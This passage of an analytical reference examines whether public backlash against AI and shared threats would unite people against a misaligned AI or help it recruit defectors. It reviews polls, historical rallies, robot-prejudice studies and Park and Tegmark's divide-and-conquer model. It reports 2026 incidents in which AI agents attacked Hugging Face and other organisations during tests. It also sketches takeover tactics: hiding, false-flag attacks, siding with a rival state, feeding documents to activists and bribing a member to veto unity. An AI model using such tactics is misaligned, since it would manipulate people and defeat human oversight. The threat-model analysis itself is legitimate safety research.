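Threats are more common. CNN found that police in dozens of communities had responded to more than 100 reports of threats connected with data centres in a year, and ynet notes that these almost never led to violence. The Miami Herald reports that Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May over death threats about a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The Soufan Center, which studies extremism, monitored posts about data centres for a year, mainly on X and Reddit. It found hundreds with threatening language, but these were a small fraction of the total, and most of the direct threats were against buildings or equipment.

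The movement's leaders have rejected the violence. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says the suspect posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server over about two years. Stop AI, a separate group, also condemned the attack, and both groups denied that the suspect had ever been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Some people online were less restrained. Heatmap quotes popular replies to news of the Indianapolis shooting, including one from someone who said they would vote to acquit the gunman.

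When an algorithm denies someone a benefit or replaces a worker, often nobody in particular decided to hurt that person. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence, theorizes that people then turn their anger on visible targets, such as a councillor or a power substation, but doesn't test this. If the theory is right, the anger could miss a misaligned AI entirely, since an AI with no face or address is harder to attack than the official who approved its building.

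### More use, little more affection

AI use grew alongside the backlash. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Pew found in 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. Yet half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

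These results are compatible. A man in Ohio can use a chatbot to write his letters and vote against the data centre at the end of his road, because the chatbot will work just as well from a data centre in Texas. He may also think AI is bad for society but that he would achieve nothing by being the only one to give it up. Other people have little choice, because their employers expect them to use AI.

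The experiments on algorithm aversion show people becoming more comfortable with AI for particular tasks, which would help explain the rise in use. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects Americans to keep demanding AI even as it becomes more expensive to supply.

The gap between use and approval slightly favors a misaligned AI seeking human collaborators. Millions of people who tell pollsters they distrust AI already use it when it helps them. Renting servers to an AI that has escaped human control is much worse than asking a chatbot for a recipe, so habit alone would not lead these people to collaborate with one. But their disapproval in surveys doesn't show that they would turn down a good offer.

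### Testing the machine-breaking conditions

This table applies the three conditions from the history of machine-breaking to each target of anger. The judgements are this reference's own.

| Target of anger | Local and breakable? | Losses widely shared? | Authorities unwilling to defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Yes, especially before construction | Yes, through bills, water and noise | Often true of local officials, rarely of national ones |
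| AI companies | Only their offices and staff | Partly | Divided |
| AI that replaces workers | Only in a particular workplace | Unevenly, so far | Rarely |
| AI as an enemy | No, since a model can run in many places | Everyone would lose, but few feel it yet | Yes, if they recognise the danger |

Data centres meet the first two conditions well. Opponents don't have to destroy property, because a council can refuse permission before construction starts. Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education or income, so a campaigner can expect sympathy from most neighbours.

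The authorities are divided over data centres. In 2025 West Virginia reduced local governments' power over them, according to Fortune (2026). Officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to block it. Developers have sued local governments in Michigan and North Carolina. Trump supports the industry. Republican leaders of a House committee asked for an investigation into whether China was secretly funding its opponents, a claim that a columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called unsubstantiated.

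Because the authorities are divided, opponents will probably delay data centres in some places and push them to others. Jamison expects projects to move between states, and Morgan Stanley told investors that new rules could split the country into areas that allow data centres and areas that don't. Similarly, Wiltshire kept out gig mills while the woollen industry moved to Yorkshire. Musk responded to the election by posting that data centres in space looked appealing.

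The ballot measures would slow the growth of AI a little, but they would do much less against a misaligned AI that already existed, because they were mostly about new data centres. The United States already had 1,393 data centres in operation in October 2026, and a model that escaped could also use data centres in other countries.

### What the backlash would do to recruitment

There is good evidence that many people dislike AI, and some evidence that supporting the industry has become embarrassing. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the centre of AI development, but he turned against new data centres before the election, which he still lost. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees objected. An optimist could argue that people who already dislike AI will be harder for one to recruit,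 and that anyone tempted to help it will face more anger from the people around them. Nobody has shown that the embarrassment would extend to secretly helping a misaligned AI, although people probably wouldn't forgive that more readily than a campaign donation.

The backlash has also created organisations that could resist an AI. Members of the 833 opposition groups know their local officials and can fill a public meeting, and some have learned where a data centre gets its power. If the authorities needed to disconnect a data centre in an emergency, neighbours who already wanted it gone would be unlikely to object. But none of these groups has yet tried to stop an AI system, and they are used to campaigns that last months, while an AI might move much faster.

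A pessimist would reply that much of the anger is about companies and local harms, and that a misaligned AI could exploit this anger. Suppose a woman in Ohio is fighting a data centre, and an anonymous source sends her documents showing that the developer lied about water use. The source is an AI that has escaped from the developer's biggest customer. If she discovers what it is and what it wants, and keeps helping because it is hurting a company she hates, she becomes a defector, though she may not feel she has changed sides.

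Under the rule for one person's choice, the two effects could offset each other. In the worked case, if the backlash triples the stigma, *S*, from 10 to 30, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.65. If the person also gets satisfaction from harming the companies, raising *v* from 0 to 30, the threshold falls to 0.5, lower than before the backlash. We don't know which effect would be larger in reality.

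*Beyond Misuse* warns about two kinds of insiders who might attack AI companies: workers whom automation has displaced or devalued, and AI researchers who have come to regret their work. The same people might attract an AI looking for accomplices, because they have both a grievance and access.

The backlash could also divide people by party, with one side defending AI simply because the other attacks it. So far this has happened only to a limited extent. In Gallup's poll, 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed a local data centre, though Democrats were much more likely to be strongly opposed (56% compared with 39%). The gap was wider in campaigns, where Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. If Republican voters come to see opposition to AI as a Democratic cause, they might be more sympathetic to a misaligned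 AI that presented itself as a national asset.

The pessimist's case is weakest in assuming that people who hate AI companies would trust an AI that attacked those companies. They might hate the AI even more, since many of them expect AI to harm society whoever owns it. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people an AI's request for help and telling only half of them that the AI had turned against the company that built it. Until someone runs such an experiment, we can only guess whether hostility to AI companies makes people more willing or less willing to help an AI.

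## Whether a shared threat unites people

People who are angry about AI for different reasons might come to share a single opponent if they faced a threat that nobody could ignore. The hopeful argument about defectors relies on this in its third premise, that a visible threat strengthens the counterforces. Psychology and history offer some support for it, but in most real cases the unity was partial or brief.

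### The common-enemy hypothesis

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that conflict with outsiders draws the members of a group together. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser argued that this happens only if members already care enough about the group to want to preserve it and think the threat is to all of them rather than to some of them. Otherwise, he thought, the threat may break the group apart. An AI takeover would threaten nearly everyone, but most people may not care about humanity as a group in this way.

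Psychologists have a related idea, the common ingroup identity model, which *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) credits to Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio. According to this model, people who start to see two groups as parts of one larger group extend their in-group favouritism to those they used to see as outsiders.

The best-known experiment on the subject took place in 1954 at Robbers Cave, a state park in Oklahoma. Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 eleven-year-old boys into two groups and set them against each other in a tournament. The groups raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags. When they were brought together for meals, they threw food at each other. The researchers then created problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply, which they blamed on vandals, and a truck that wouldn't start. After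 several of these problems, the two groups became much friendlier.

Sherif had tried using a common enemy in an earlier camp, where two hostile groups teamed up to play against boys from outside the camp. This reduced the hostility, but he disliked the method because it risked replacing a small conflict with a larger one.

Critics doubt how much Robbers Cave can tell us. The boys were all white, Protestant and middle-class, so they had a lot in common before the researchers separated them. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry describes a camp that Sherif ran in 1953 and then abandoned. The boys there had made friends before the researchers split them up, and they refused to turn on each other. Some suspected that the adults were causing the trouble. This suggests that the Robbers Cave result depended on careful staging.

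### Six studies with robots

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested whether robots could be the outsiders that make humans feel like one group. They state a total of 3,312 participants across six studies, but the final samples they report add up to 3,022.

| Study | People | How robots came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | People rated how anxious robots made them | More anxiety about robots went with less prejudice (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
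| 2 | 323 | People read that robots were taking human jobs, or that this was a fad | They rejected 0.38 of four groups as neighbours, against 0.59 |
| 3 | 599 | Some people rated a humanoid robot, as well as humans, for roles such as doctor or a child's spouse | They rated human outsiders 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| 4 | 729 | People shared out imaginary bonuses in a community with or without robots | White workers' advantage over Black workers was $1.29 with robots and $4.67 without |
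| 5 | 583 | People wrote about the growing robot workforce, a time they were anxious, or breakfast | They identified with one more group out of 12, but were no less prejudiced |
| 6 | 607 | Some people read that robots might soon marry humans and run for office | They felt closer to humanity and rated human outsiders 5.2 points higher |

The outsiders were immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation. In the last study, the effect was about the same for White, Black and Hispanic Americans. The average effect across all the studies was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. If prejudice follows a bell curve, the average person who had been thinking about robots was less prejudiced than about 60% of those who had not.

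Several of the results are open to doubt. In the first study, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from that person's answers before running the main analysis. This can create a negative correlation by itself, because someone who rates robots above her own average must rate something else below it. In the second study, two of the three differences only just reached statistical significance, and the third did not.

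The third study had a much clearer result, but participants also had to rate a robot as a possible son-in-law. Any human may have seemed acceptable by comparison, even if participants didn't like immigrants any better. Participants in the sixth study were asked in the text to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to telling them what the researchers hoped to find.

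The fourth study is more convincing because people divided a budget instead of rating groups. When robots were present, the gap between White and Black workers' bonuses shrank by $3.37, on an average bonus of $100. The smaller gap between White and Asian workers also shrank, but not significantly.

I would treat the fifth study as a failure to find the main effect. Jackson and colleagues point out that people who identified with more groups were less prejudiced, and that writing about robots made people identify with more groups. But the link between identification and prejudice could exist even if writing about robots changed nobody's prejudice.

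All six studies measured attitudes in a single session, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. They also concerned robot workers rather than robot enemies that participants had to fight. In *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), the same researchers nevertheless compare the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which people put aside their differences to fight off aliens.

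### More robots, more prejudice

Jackson and colleagues also collected data from 37 countries and found the opposite pattern. The countries that automated fastest over 42 years had the largest increases in open prejudice towards outsiders, partly because unemployment had risen. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* likewise describes automation as straining relations between native-born workers and immigrants, since both compete for the remaining jobs.

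Jackson and colleagues suggest that both findings can be true because people think of automation in two ways. A humanoid robot in a factory looks like a member of another group, so it reminds workers of what they share. A self-checkout till looks like equipment, and a cashier who loses hours to it may notice only that more people now want the same job. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* adds that automation often removes jobs by leaving posts unfilled. Because no robot visibly replaces a worker, people who can't find work may blame immigrants instead.

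This explanation is sensible, but Jackson and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and left it for others to test. No independent team seems to have repeated the six experiments.

The closest study to a follow-up is *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023), which reports surveys of mostly Chinese participants. People with more hands-on knowledge of AI identified more strongly with all humans, relative to how strongly they identified with Chinese people. This held among 981 people after adjusting for education, time abroad and feeling threatened by AI. However, people who learn about AI may already have been more cosmopolitan, which a survey taken at one time can't rule out.

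Other evidence suggests that humanlike AI has the opposite effect. Kim and McGill (2025), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine seems socially and emotionally capable, people see it as more human and then see real people as less human. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) therefore advises companies to emphasise how AI differs from humans. If both lines of research are right, AI unites people when it seems alien but may divide them when it seems friendly, so a misaligned AI seeking human helpers would presumably choose to seem friendly.

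### Rallies and how they fade

Threats outside the laboratory sometimes unite people quickly. In Gallup's polls, George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% two weeks later, mostly because Democrats changed their minds about him. It stayed unusually high for more than a year and fell below 60% in January 2003. Jimmy Carter's approval rose from 32% to 58% within three months of the seizure of American hostages in Iran in November 1979, but had fallen back to where it began by the next summer.

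Large rallies in support of a president during a crisis are famous because they are exceptional. Bradley Lian and John Oneal studied 102 occasions between 1950 and 1984 when the United States used military force, and found that the president's approval did not change on average. The political scientist Richard Brody argued that a rally depends largely on whether opposition politicians hold back their criticism. If they do, the public hears one account of the crisis, but once they start to disagree again, their supporters follow them.

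Approval of a president is also a narrow kind of unity. Most Americans drew together, but some attacked fellow citizens they associated with the enemy. The FBI recorded 28 anti-Muslim hate crimes in 2000 and 481 in 2001.

### What the pandemic did

The COVID-19 pandemic is a better comparison with an AI takeover, because the virus threatened every country and no country was the enemy. At first many governments became more popular. But in the summer of 2020 the Pew Research Center found that people in 14 wealthy countries were almost evenly split on whether their country had become more united or more divided. In Denmark 72% said more united, while in the United States 77% said more divided. A year later, a median of 61% across 17 countries said more divided, as did 88% of Americans.

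A comparison with Canada suggests that the virus itself did not make Americans divide by party. A team led by Eric Merkley found that in the spring of 2020, Canadian politicians of all parties took the pandemic seriously and their voters largely agreed with one another. In the United States, Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky found that Democrats and Republicans already differed in March 2020 in how much they worried and how often they washed their hands. The division lasted even when it was deadly. After vaccines became available to all adults, the excess death rate among registered Republicans in Florida and Ohio was 43% higher than among Democrats.

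Countries cooperated less well with each other. By April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical supplies, according to the World Trade Organization. COVAX, the programme meant to share vaccines fairly around the world, planned to supply 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. Scientists did share the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence within weeks of the first reports, which made the vaccines possible.

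A study of 67 countries led by Jay Van Bavel found that people who identified strongly with their nation were more likely to keep a physical distance from others and support public health measures. This is encouraging evidence about group loyalty, but the loyalty was to a country, and the same feeling can lead a government to keep its vaccines for its own citizens.

### Four conditions for unity

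These cases suggest that a threat is most likely to unite people when

- they can see it;
- they agree on who or what is behind it;
- nearly all of them stand to lose;
- acting together looks useful.

Like the conditions for successful resistance to machines, this list is this reference's own reading of a small number of cases.

The attacks of September 2001 met all four conditions for Americans, but the pandemic met them unevenly. Most people could see the danger, but they disagreed about whether to blame China, their own government or press exaggeration. The old had much more to lose from the virus than the young, and a restaurant owner might lose more from the lockdown than from the virus. At Robbers Cave, the stalled truck made joint action look useful because neither group could pull it alone.

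A threat can meet these conditions and still not unite people. China's Nationalists and Communists agreed in 1937 to fight the Japanese invasion together. Both could see the danger, blamed Japan, and had much to lose. But in January 1941, with Japan still occupying much of the country, Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army and killed thousands of its soldiers. Each side expected to fight the other for control of China later and wanted to be stronger then. Governments that see each other as rivals over AI could reason the same way.

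### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most public case so far of AI systems acting against human wishes. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

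Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after revealing that its agents had probed US government websites.

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. One Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. On 29 September, he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies.

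The United States and China agreed to talk. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Rivals are safer when they can warn each other about accidents, but this falls well short of joint action, and neither government promised to slow down AI development.

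### Opinion before and after July

The attack seems to have had little effect on public opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in September whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said it would. The share had been 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026, before any of these incidents, so the larger change came before them.

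Questions about daily life may be a poor test, because a person can fear rogue agents and still expect AI to be useful at work. Questions about survival would be better, but pollsters have mostly changed the wording from one poll to the next. In April 2025, 56% of Americans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about a possibility more easily than they can believe in a threat, so we can learn little about the attack's effect from the 17-point difference.

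People broadly agree about what to do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

But the incidents only partly met the four conditions. The attack was visible to people who followed the news, but it killed nobody and did not interrupt most people's lives.

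Americans also disagree about where the danger comes from. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in mid-September. People who worry more about human misuse see the enemy as a criminal, a foreign government or a company.

For a threat to unite people, nearly everyone must stand to lose from it. That condition is the hardest to meet while people expect AI to help their own side. According to CBS News, most Americans wanted to slow AI down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Other polls suggest that Americans care less about the race. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress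 to stay ahead of countries like China. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since Fox made people choose between caution and speed, and caution is easy to choose. The CBS answers suggest that many Americans would like everyone to slow down as long as the United States stays ahead.

People may also doubt that acting together would help. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks and that he had no way to control what AI became. Many people also distrust the institutions that would have to organise a response. In the same poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

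Democrats and Republicans are divided over AI, but not yet as deeply as they were over COVID-19. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If Brody is right about rallies, the gap will depend on what party leaders say. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that politicians could easily exploit existing disagreements about AI's effect on the economy. Trump already opposes a slowdown, though two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI.

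### A threat that hides or takes sides

All this evidence concerns threats that people knew about. An AI that kept quiet until it no longer needed to hide would give humans nothing to unite against, and people who were suspicious of it might seem paranoid.

An AI could also make visible attacks that look like someone else's. If a power grid failed and the evidence pointed to Chinese hackers, Americans might unite behind their president against China, which would help the AI. Engineers who thought of their company's model as "ours" would have even more reason to cover for it.

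An AI might do even better by taking sides than by hiding. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany, and then divided Poland with it and sold it grain and oil. Germany was dangerous but useful to the Soviet government for nearly two years, and the Soviet Union joined Britain's side only when Germany invaded it in June 1941. An AI that attacked one country's banks while giving a rival excellent weapons designs would put the rival's leaders in a similar position. They might know that the AI would eventually turn on them and still prefer to deal with that later. Their citizens who helped the AI would not be traitors in the eyes of their own government, so neither stigma nor the courts would restrain them.

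A threat that unites people at first can still leave some of them more willing to defect later. Suppose an AI reveals itself in a failed attack, and public anger raises stigma, *S*, from 10 to 30 and the chance of punishment, *k*, from 0.5 to 0.8. In the worked case, this raises the threshold for defecting from 0.55 to about 0.73. The attack came close, so one person raises her estimate of the AI's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but she stays loyal because 60% is below the new threshold. A year later the anger has faded, as Carter's rally did, and *S*, *k* and the threshold have returned to their original values. If she remembers how close the attack came and her estimate is still 60%, she is now willing to defect, although she was not before the attack.

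## A formal model of unity and defection

People who share a threat often fail to unite even when nearly all of them would benefit from uniting. Park and Tegmark (2023) offer a mathematical explanation in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They model a conflict between a "pro-human movement", which wants to limit AI to uses that help workers, and an "AI replacement movement", which wants no such limits.

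Park and Tegmark had in mind the failure of other workers to support digital artists. In 2022 some artists warned that image generators would take their work, while others thought the pictures were too poor to worry about. Within a year the pictures were much better and many artists were losing income, but few people in other jobs helped them. One campaigner had trouble finding a lawyer for the artists. Park and Tegmark suggest that lawyers might have been more willing to help if they had realised that AI could replace them too.

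### A war of single battles

The first half of the model works like the gambler's ruin, a problem in which two gamblers bet one coin at a time until one has none left. The pro-human movement starts with one coin for each of its *m* separate parts, and its opponent starts with one for each of its *n* parts. The winner of each battle takes a coin from the other side.

Each battle is between one part of each movement. If the opponent has *s* times the pro-human movement's total strength, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts, the opponent is *x* = *sm*/*n* times as strong in any one battle. The odds of each battle are then *x* to 1 in the opponent's favour, and the pro-human movement's chance of winning the whole conflict is

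*q* = (1 − *x*^*m*) / (1 − *x*^(*m* + *n*))

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *x* = 1.

Suppose the opponent is twice as strong (*s* = 2) and has two parts (*n* = 2).

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning each battle | Chance of winning the conflict (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The second row is easy to check by hand. When each side has two coins, whichever side wins the next two battles wins the conflict. The chance of this is 1/9 for the pro-human movement and 4/9 for its opponent. If each side wins one battle, both have two coins again. A pro-human victory is therefore a quarter as likely as a defeat, so its probability is 0.20.

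Unity isn't always best in this model, because a movement with more parts can survive more defeats. A united movement has only one coin, so it is finished if it loses the first battle. Against a weak opponent, extra coins help more than the extra strength that comes from unity. If *s* is 0.5 in the same example, *q* is 0.76 for a united movement and 0.80 for one with two parts. Park and Tegmark prove only that complete unity is best when *s* is large enough. When *n* = 2, one part does better than two only if *s* is above two-thirds.

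### The price of uniting

In the second half of the model, the members of the pro-human movement vote on whether to merge into fewer parts. If they agree, each pays a single cost, *c*, which could be money, time or a demand she has to drop. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit, *b*, in every later period. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less she values a benefit for having to wait for it, and the whole stream of benefits is worth *b*/(*e*^*r* − 1) to her today. She refuses to unite when

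(*b*/*c*)(*q*₁ − *q*₀) / (*e*^*r* − 1) < 1

where *q*₁ is the chance of winning if the members unite and *q*₀ is the chance if they don't.

In the worked example, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning by 0.133. For a patient member with *r* = 0.1, a permanent benefit is worth about 9.5 times what she gets in one period, so she agrees if *b*/*c* is at least about 0.79. For an impatient member with *r* = 0.5, it is worth only about 1.5 times the one-period benefit, so *b*/*c* has to reach 4.9. The formula and the rest of the passage show that a high *r* makes people refuse, although one sentence in the paper attributes refusal to a low *r*.

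Park and Tegmark call refusal "defecting", but refusing is a much milder offence than knowingly helping a misaligned AI. A member who refuses may want the movement to win but be unwilling to make sacrifices for it.

### Five causes of disunity

Park and Tegmark identify five reasons why a member might refuse, each of which corresponds to a part of the formula.

| Cause | What the member thinks | In the formula |
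|---|---|---|
| Myopia | The future matters little compared with the present | High *r* |
| Naivety | The other side's victory would harm her little, compared with the cost of uniting | Low *b*/*c* |
| Collaborationism | She would be better off if the other side won | *b* below zero |
| Defeatism | The other side will win whatever anyone does | Very high perceived *s* |
| Complacency | The other side is too weak to win | Very low perceived *s* |

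Defeatism and complacency are opposite mistakes about the opponent's strength. The next table shows how a patient member (*r* = 0.1) would compare one part with two at different values of *s*, with *n* still at 2.

| Perceived *s* | *q* if united | *q* with two parts | *b*/*c* needed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | No value is enough |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
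| 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.7 |

Park and Tegmark explain complacency by saying that a member who expects to win either way sees little point in making sacrifices for unity. Under the formula, she has an even stronger reason to refuse, because at *s* = 0.5 she thinks uniting would reduce the movement's chances. She would therefore refuse even if uniting required no sacrifice.

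People are most willing to unite when they think the opponent is about twice as strong as they are, so a visible threat brings them together only up to a point. An incident that raised the perceived *s* from 0.5 to 2 would make unity much easier, but one that raised it from 2 to 10 would make a member demand six times as much benefit for the same cost. Believing that the AI will probably win makes a person more likely to help it under the rule for one person's choice, while in this model it makes people who would never help the AI give up.

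### Why a discount doesn't win over a collaborationist

Lowering *c*, the cost of unity, can win over a member who is myopic or naive, because a small enough *c* makes up for a high *r* or a low *b*. It can't win over a collaborationist, because when *b* is negative and unity raises the movement's chances, the left-hand side of the condition is negative for any positive *c*, and therefore below 1.

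Suppose a pro-human victory would make her worse off by 1 in every period, and *r* is 0.1. Those losses have a present value of −9.5. Uniting raises the chance of a pro-human victory by 0.133, so she expects to lose about 1.27 even if uniting has no other downside for her. To get her agreement, the others would have to compensate her by more than that, impose an equally large penalty for refusing, or convince her that she is wrong about which side's victory would benefit her.

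The formula has no term for stigma or punishment, although Park and Tegmark recommend something similar in their discussion. They think people should have shunned the AI researcher Rich Sutton for arguing that humanity should embrace its succession by AI, and they complain that a company made him a partner instead. They describe how angry authors got the developer Benji Smith to close Prosecraft, a site that had analysed 25,000 books without their consent. Pressure like this might make a collaborationist vote for unity.

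Collaborationists in this sense are a much broader group than defectors. Park and Tegmark include specialists who are paid well (they mention salaries of $900,000) for work that replaces other people's jobs. These specialists may benefit from automation and still be horrified by an AI that escaped human control.

### One veto is too many

The model's least realistic assumption is that unity needs everybody's consent. If one person in a thousand is a collaborationist, a movement of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a 63% chance of containing at least one, who can keep the whole movement divided. Real organisations rarely require unanimity. Park and Tegmark's best example of successful resistance is the Writers Guild of America, which won protections against AI after a 146-day strike in 2023. About 98% of the members who voted had authorised the strike, but under the model's rule the 198 who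 voted against it would have stopped it.

The rule doesn't guarantee unity even when every member would gain from it. A member who expects another to use a veto has no reason to vote in favour, since her vote won't change the result. All the members might then refuse because each expects the others to refuse.

The unanimity rule makes unity look too easy in another way. Because a single refusal blocks the merger, nobody can benefit from it without contributing. In a real movement people can, and contest theory suggests that this could make an alliance weaker than one person acting alone. *The alliance formation puzzle in contests with capacity-constraints* (Ehrlich, Harmon and Sanders, 2020) uses the example of two American football defenders who share the credit for stopping a receiver. In theory, each leaves some of the effort to the other and they succeed a third of the time, whereas one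 defender who gets all the credit succeeds half the time.

The opposite happened in the data from 8,508 plays, where two defenders stopped the receiver 48% of the time and one defender 36%. Ehrlich and colleagues think this is because players already use nearly all their speed and effort, which leaves little room for slacking. Most supporters of a political movement have plenty of effort to spare, so the football result may not apply to them.

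### Luck and the order of battles

The model's battles happen one at a time. A victory moves the pro-human movement closer to winning, but earlier results don't change the odds of later battles. In Park and Tegmark's own account of the conflict over AI, however, lawsuits, strikes, whistleblowing and lobbying go on at the same time, and the writers' contract helped the actors' union win its own.

The benefit of unity also depends heavily on how much luck affects each battle. Park and Tegmark include a more general version of the model in which the odds are *x*^(1/*R*) to 1, and a higher *R* means more luck. With *R* = 1, this is the model above. With *R* = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, a movement with two parts has a one-in-three chance of winning, the same as a united one, so there is no reason to give anything up for unity. At higher values of *R*, two parts do better than one. Unity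 still becomes the best choice if the opponent is strong enough, but Park and Tegmark don't estimate *R* or *s* for any real conflict, so we can't tell whether unity is the best choice for the movement they describe.

### Evidence chosen to illustrate

Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence "preliminary corroboration". It is no stronger than that because they chose cases that fit the model and did not look systematically for ones that don't.

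Three of the cases are military. In 1796 Napoleon, with 38,000 troops, separated the Piedmontese and Austrian armies, which together had 52,000 soldiers, and defeated the Piedmontese first. The Ottoman Empire divided its armies in the First Balkan War of 1912–13 and lost them one after another. In North Africa during the Second World War, 36,000 British troops defeated 150,000 Italians whose camps were too far apart to help each other.

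These cases support the half of the model about battles, since scattered forces did lose to smaller or more concentrated ones. They are much weaker evidence about why people refuse to unite. The Ottoman and Italian armies each already belonged to a single state, and their commanders had spread them too thinly, so the soldiers were not deciding whether to join forces.

The corporate cases are closer to politics. Packaging companies and their allies founded Keep America Beautiful, whose campaigns against litter shifted the blame for waste from manufacturers to individuals. The plastics industry promoted recycling although scientists had warned its executives in 1973 that sorting plastic was "infeasible". Park and Tegmark argue that both campaigns divided environmentalists between those who wanted to deal with waste immediately and those who wanted companies to produce less of it. Their argument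 is plausible, but they don't measure how divided environmentalists were before and after the campaigns.

Park and Tegmark also quote AI industry leaders whose statements could encourage each of the five causes. For example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison that could make people complacent. Park and Tegmark acknowledge that the quotations don't prove an intention to divide anyone. The quotations also don't show that anyone who heard them became less willing to cooperate.

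Park and Tegmark also say that throughout history, groups facing a common threat have found it advantageous to unite, but many groups that would have gained from uniting didn't. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui asks why theories of international relations assume that states will check a rising power when one state came to dominate all the others in ancient China. Such cases fit the claim that disunity is dangerous. To find out which of the five causes matters most, researchers would need to compare groups that united with similar groups that didn't.

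### An opponent that chooses its targets

The opponent in Park and Tegmark's model is a movement of people who favour replacing human workers, not a misaligned AI. Like the pro-human movement, it consists of parts that can disagree and split. Park and Tegmark see whistleblowers at AI companies as one way to divide it. By their formula, if the opponent in the worked example had four parts instead of two, a united pro-human movement's chance of winning would rise from 0.33 to 0.52. Copies of one AI model might be much harder to turn against each other and, unlike human whistleblowers, would have no salaries to lose or lawyers to consult.

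The modelled opponent also does nothing to influence how its enemies vote. Other models include an opponent that reacts, and their results vary. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews the research on when a shared enemy makes people cooperate. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) finds that an intelligent attacker can make joint defence more likely if it can see who has failed to defend themselves, presumably because nobody wants to be the easy target. But *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) finds that an enemy that attacks the links between people can either encourage them to form an efficient network or cause the network to fall apart.

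A misaligned AI could also offer private bribes. Suppose a patient member of the movement in the worked example has *b* equal to *c*. Uniting is worth 1.27 times its cost to her, so she expects a net gain of only 0.27*c*. An AI could offer her slightly more than that to vote against unity, and her veto would stop the whole movement from uniting. If the movement decided by majority instead, the same bribe would buy only one vote.

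## Ruling through a few allies and many compliers

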